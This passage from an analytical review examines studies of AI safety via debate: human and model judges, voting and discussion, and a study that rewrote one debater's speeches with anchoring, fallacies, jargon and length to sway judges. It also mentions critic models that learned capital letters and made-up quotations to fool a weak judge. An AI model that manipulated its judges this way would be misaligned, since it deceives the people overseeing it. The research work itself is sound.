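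The higher accuracy is a reason to doubt that GPT-4o with personas imitated the human judges well. After debates, GPT-4o agreed with the human judges 66.1% of the time with personas and 67.9% without. Even if their errors were unrelated, two judges as accurate as the humans and their imitations would agree about 61% of the time. The personas made GPT-4o a better judge of these claims, but after debates they didn't bring its verdicts closer to the human judges' verdicts.

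### Less familiar science

Carro, Mester and colleagues studied debaters' beliefs in 2025 and then judges' beliefs in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The later study covers 507 human decisions on ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about.

Each person first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. They then chose between two specific statements and gave their confidence. In this example, the specific statements were that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded research and gave up because the idea wasn't viable.

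Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the specific statements in three rounds of simultaneous speeches, with at most 100 words per speech. The judge read the debate without asking questions and then answered again. Each judge saw only one debate, so nobody could learn from earlier ones.

Debaters also had to stay consistent with the matching general statement. The researchers added this rule to stop them from drifting towards the same position. In the published example, the honest debater points out that Concorde carried passengers from 1976, and its opponent says, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The rule may also have made lying harder, because without it the opponent could have admitted that Concorde existed and lied only about American policy.

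| What people did | People | Right before | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | |

### What a rise from 41% shows

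The main result is that the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). Ninety-two people guessing between two answers would score 41.3% or lower about 6% of the time, so the low starting score may be partly bad luck. If so, their accuracy would tend to move back towards 50% on a second attempt even if the debate taught them nothing. The experiment can't measure this effect directly because no group answered twice without help.

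But chance alone doesn't explain how people changed their answers. Of the 38 people who started with the right answer, only 4 abandoned it, whereas about half would have if everyone had guessed again. Of the 54 who started with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one.

The two discussion groups are a useful check because they read the same kind of debate and also started near 50%. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. 58 people switched from a wrong answer to a right one and 25 did the reverse, a difference that would be very unlikely if debate had no effect. So about 10 points is a better estimate of the gain than 16.

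The final accuracy of 57.6% is also modest. A group of 92 people who were guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time, and the lead over consultancy's 48.8% could easily be chance. People with the false general belief improved the most, from 20.0% to 44.4%, but most of them were still wrong after the debate.

Debate did better than consultancy mainly because it misled fewer judges who started with the right answer. Consultants corrected 16 of the 39 judges who started with the wrong answer, a slightly larger share than debate did, but misled 18 of the 41 who started with the right one. In the COVID-19 experiment, debate also misled fewer judges than consultancy and corrected errors about as often. In the newer study, consultancy raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without improving their accuracy.

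The researchers asked another group about a related fact after the debate, to see whether people had learned something more general. The participants were right 58.4% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing.

### Voting and discussion

Theorists had proposed juries as a partial remedy for judges' systematic errors. To estimate how juries would do, the researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both increases were significant, but the group members never met, and most of their answers were already counted in the table above.

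Voting also magnifies changes around 50%. If each member is right with probability a and they err independently, a majority of three is right with probability

3a² − 2a³.

When individual voters are right 46% of the time, the majority is right 44% of the time, and when individuals are right 59% of the time, the majority is right 63% of the time. The 13-point improvement these voters achieved individually therefore becomes a 19-point improvement in majorities. Weighted voting's lead over simple voting comes from only two of the 72 groups.

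Groups of two to four people chatted for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy barely changed. In the mixed groups, one person exchanged messages with two models, each assigned to defend one of the statements. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, which was not significant.

### Mixed results for model judges

Models also served as judges, both with and without instructions to hold a true or false general belief. An asterisk marks a significant change.

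| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% without an assigned belief. The larger models had probably learned most of the facts in training, so they had less to gain from a debate than people did.

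An assigned belief is a poor substitute for a real one. The model was instructed to answer from a given perspective, but also to change its mind if the debate gave it good enough reasons. A model that kept a false belief may have been unpersuaded, or it may have been following the first instruction. When assigned false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4 answered correctly 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after.

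Panels of models with assigned beliefs did no better when they voted, and adding judges didn't help. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven varied judges from 58.3% to 64.3%, but these judges differed in both model and persona, so it is unclear which kind of variety mattered.

### Manipulating one side

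In both these studies, the two sides argued in much the same style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) changed one side's arguments to exploit known weaknesses in human judgement.

The debates were about four detective stories that the judges hadn't read. In one, a school's star quarterback disappears. One debater correctly accuses his mother, and the other says he staged the disappearance himself. The mother claims he left his packed lunch at home, but it is in his locker at school.

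In each debate, the two sides alternated for six turns. Each side described the scene, argued for its suspect, and then gave a rebuttal. The researchers generated a plain version of each debate and rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal using one of four techniques. They rewrote the true side in half of the manipulated debates and the false side in the other half.

| Technique | Change to the speeches | Shift towards that side | p-value |
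|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | repositions earlier information, because people give too much weight to what they learn first | 9.2 points | 0.105 |
| Fallacies | uses faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 points | 0.201 |
| Jargon | uses technical or legal-sounding language | 7.2 points | 0.201 |
| Length | says more and adds a supporting reason | 11.1 points | 0.052 |

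Each of the 369 judges read one debate. Taken together, the techniques moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). If two suspects would otherwise split the votes evenly, the manipulated side would get about 59%.

No single technique had a significant effect, since only a fraction of the judges saw each one. The results give no evidence that one technique works better than another. Length had the largest estimated effect, but the longer arguments included an extra reason, which could have persuaded judges on its merits.

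Six models judged each manipulated debate, and the researchers regenerated it unless at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away. This process selected debates for their effect, so the 8.6 points don't measure the effect of a typical use of jargon or a fallacy. However, this selection resembles a debater optimising against a judge, and speeches chosen for their effect on models also worked on people.

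### A rebuttal that missed the manipulation

The effect persisted even though every debate ended with a rebuttal from each side. But the researchers reused the opponent's speeches from the plain version, so the opponent's rebuttal answered an argument that the judge never saw. It couldn't point out the fallacy or explain the jargon. The experiment shows that a rebuttal turn alone isn't enough to protect a judge, but it didn't test whether a rebuttal aimed at the manipulation would work.

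Only 30% of judges identified the manipulated side when asked after the verdict. They had voted for it less often than the other judges (48% against 63%). Spotting the manipulation may have made them less likely to vote for that side. But since the question came after the verdict, having voted against a side may also have made them quicker to call it biased.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues describe this as a substantial order effect, but the true side always spoke first in two of the four stories and always second in the other two, so the first two may just have been easier.

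### How debate can help judges and still reward manipulation

| | COVID-19 claims | Unfamiliar science | Detective stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of speeches | in turn | simultaneous | in turn |
| Rounds | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Judge can ask questions | yes | no | no |
| Evidence | cited web pages | the debaters' own knowledge | facts from the story |
| Compared with | consultancy and the first answer | consultancy and the first answer | the same debate without manipulation |

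The detective study had no consultancy condition and no verdicts from before the debate, so it can't show whether debate helped on average. It also doesn't contradict the other two studies.

Suppose judges without help can only guess, so they choose the true side 50% of the time, and that this rises to 60% after a debate without manipulation. If manipulation adds 8.6 points to the win rate of whichever side uses it, the true side wins 68.6% of the time when it manipulates and 51.4% when its opponent does. If each happens equally often, accuracy is still 60%, and debate looks 10 points better than guessing.

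Judges remain more accurate than they would be without a debate, but the manipulative speech wins more often on either side, so training would teach a debater to manipulate. The effects might cancel out if both sides learn the same tricks, but Liu and colleagues never had both sides manipulate in the same debate. They also told the models which techniques to use, so their results don't show that training would produce those techniques. Critic models trained by Google DeepMind did learn to use capital letters and made-up quotations against a weakened model judge.

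### What a test of turns would take

All three studies kept the number of rounds fixed, so none can show whether people needed the rebuttals. The comparisons with consultancy can't show this either, because consultancy also had three rounds. The readers of the science debates might have reached the same verdicts after the opening speeches alone. In the COVID-19 debates, some of the benefit may have come from the judges' own questions.

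Researchers could randomly assign each person to see one, two or three rounds of the debate. Asking the same person for an answer after every round would require fewer participants, but people may stick to an answer once they have given it. To test manipulation, researchers could compare the existing rebuttals with new ones that answer the manipulated speech.

Based on the margin of error in the detective study, for an 80% chance of detecting the change, such a test would need roughly 1,300 judges if better rebuttals remove the whole 8.6-point effect and about 5,000 if they halve it.
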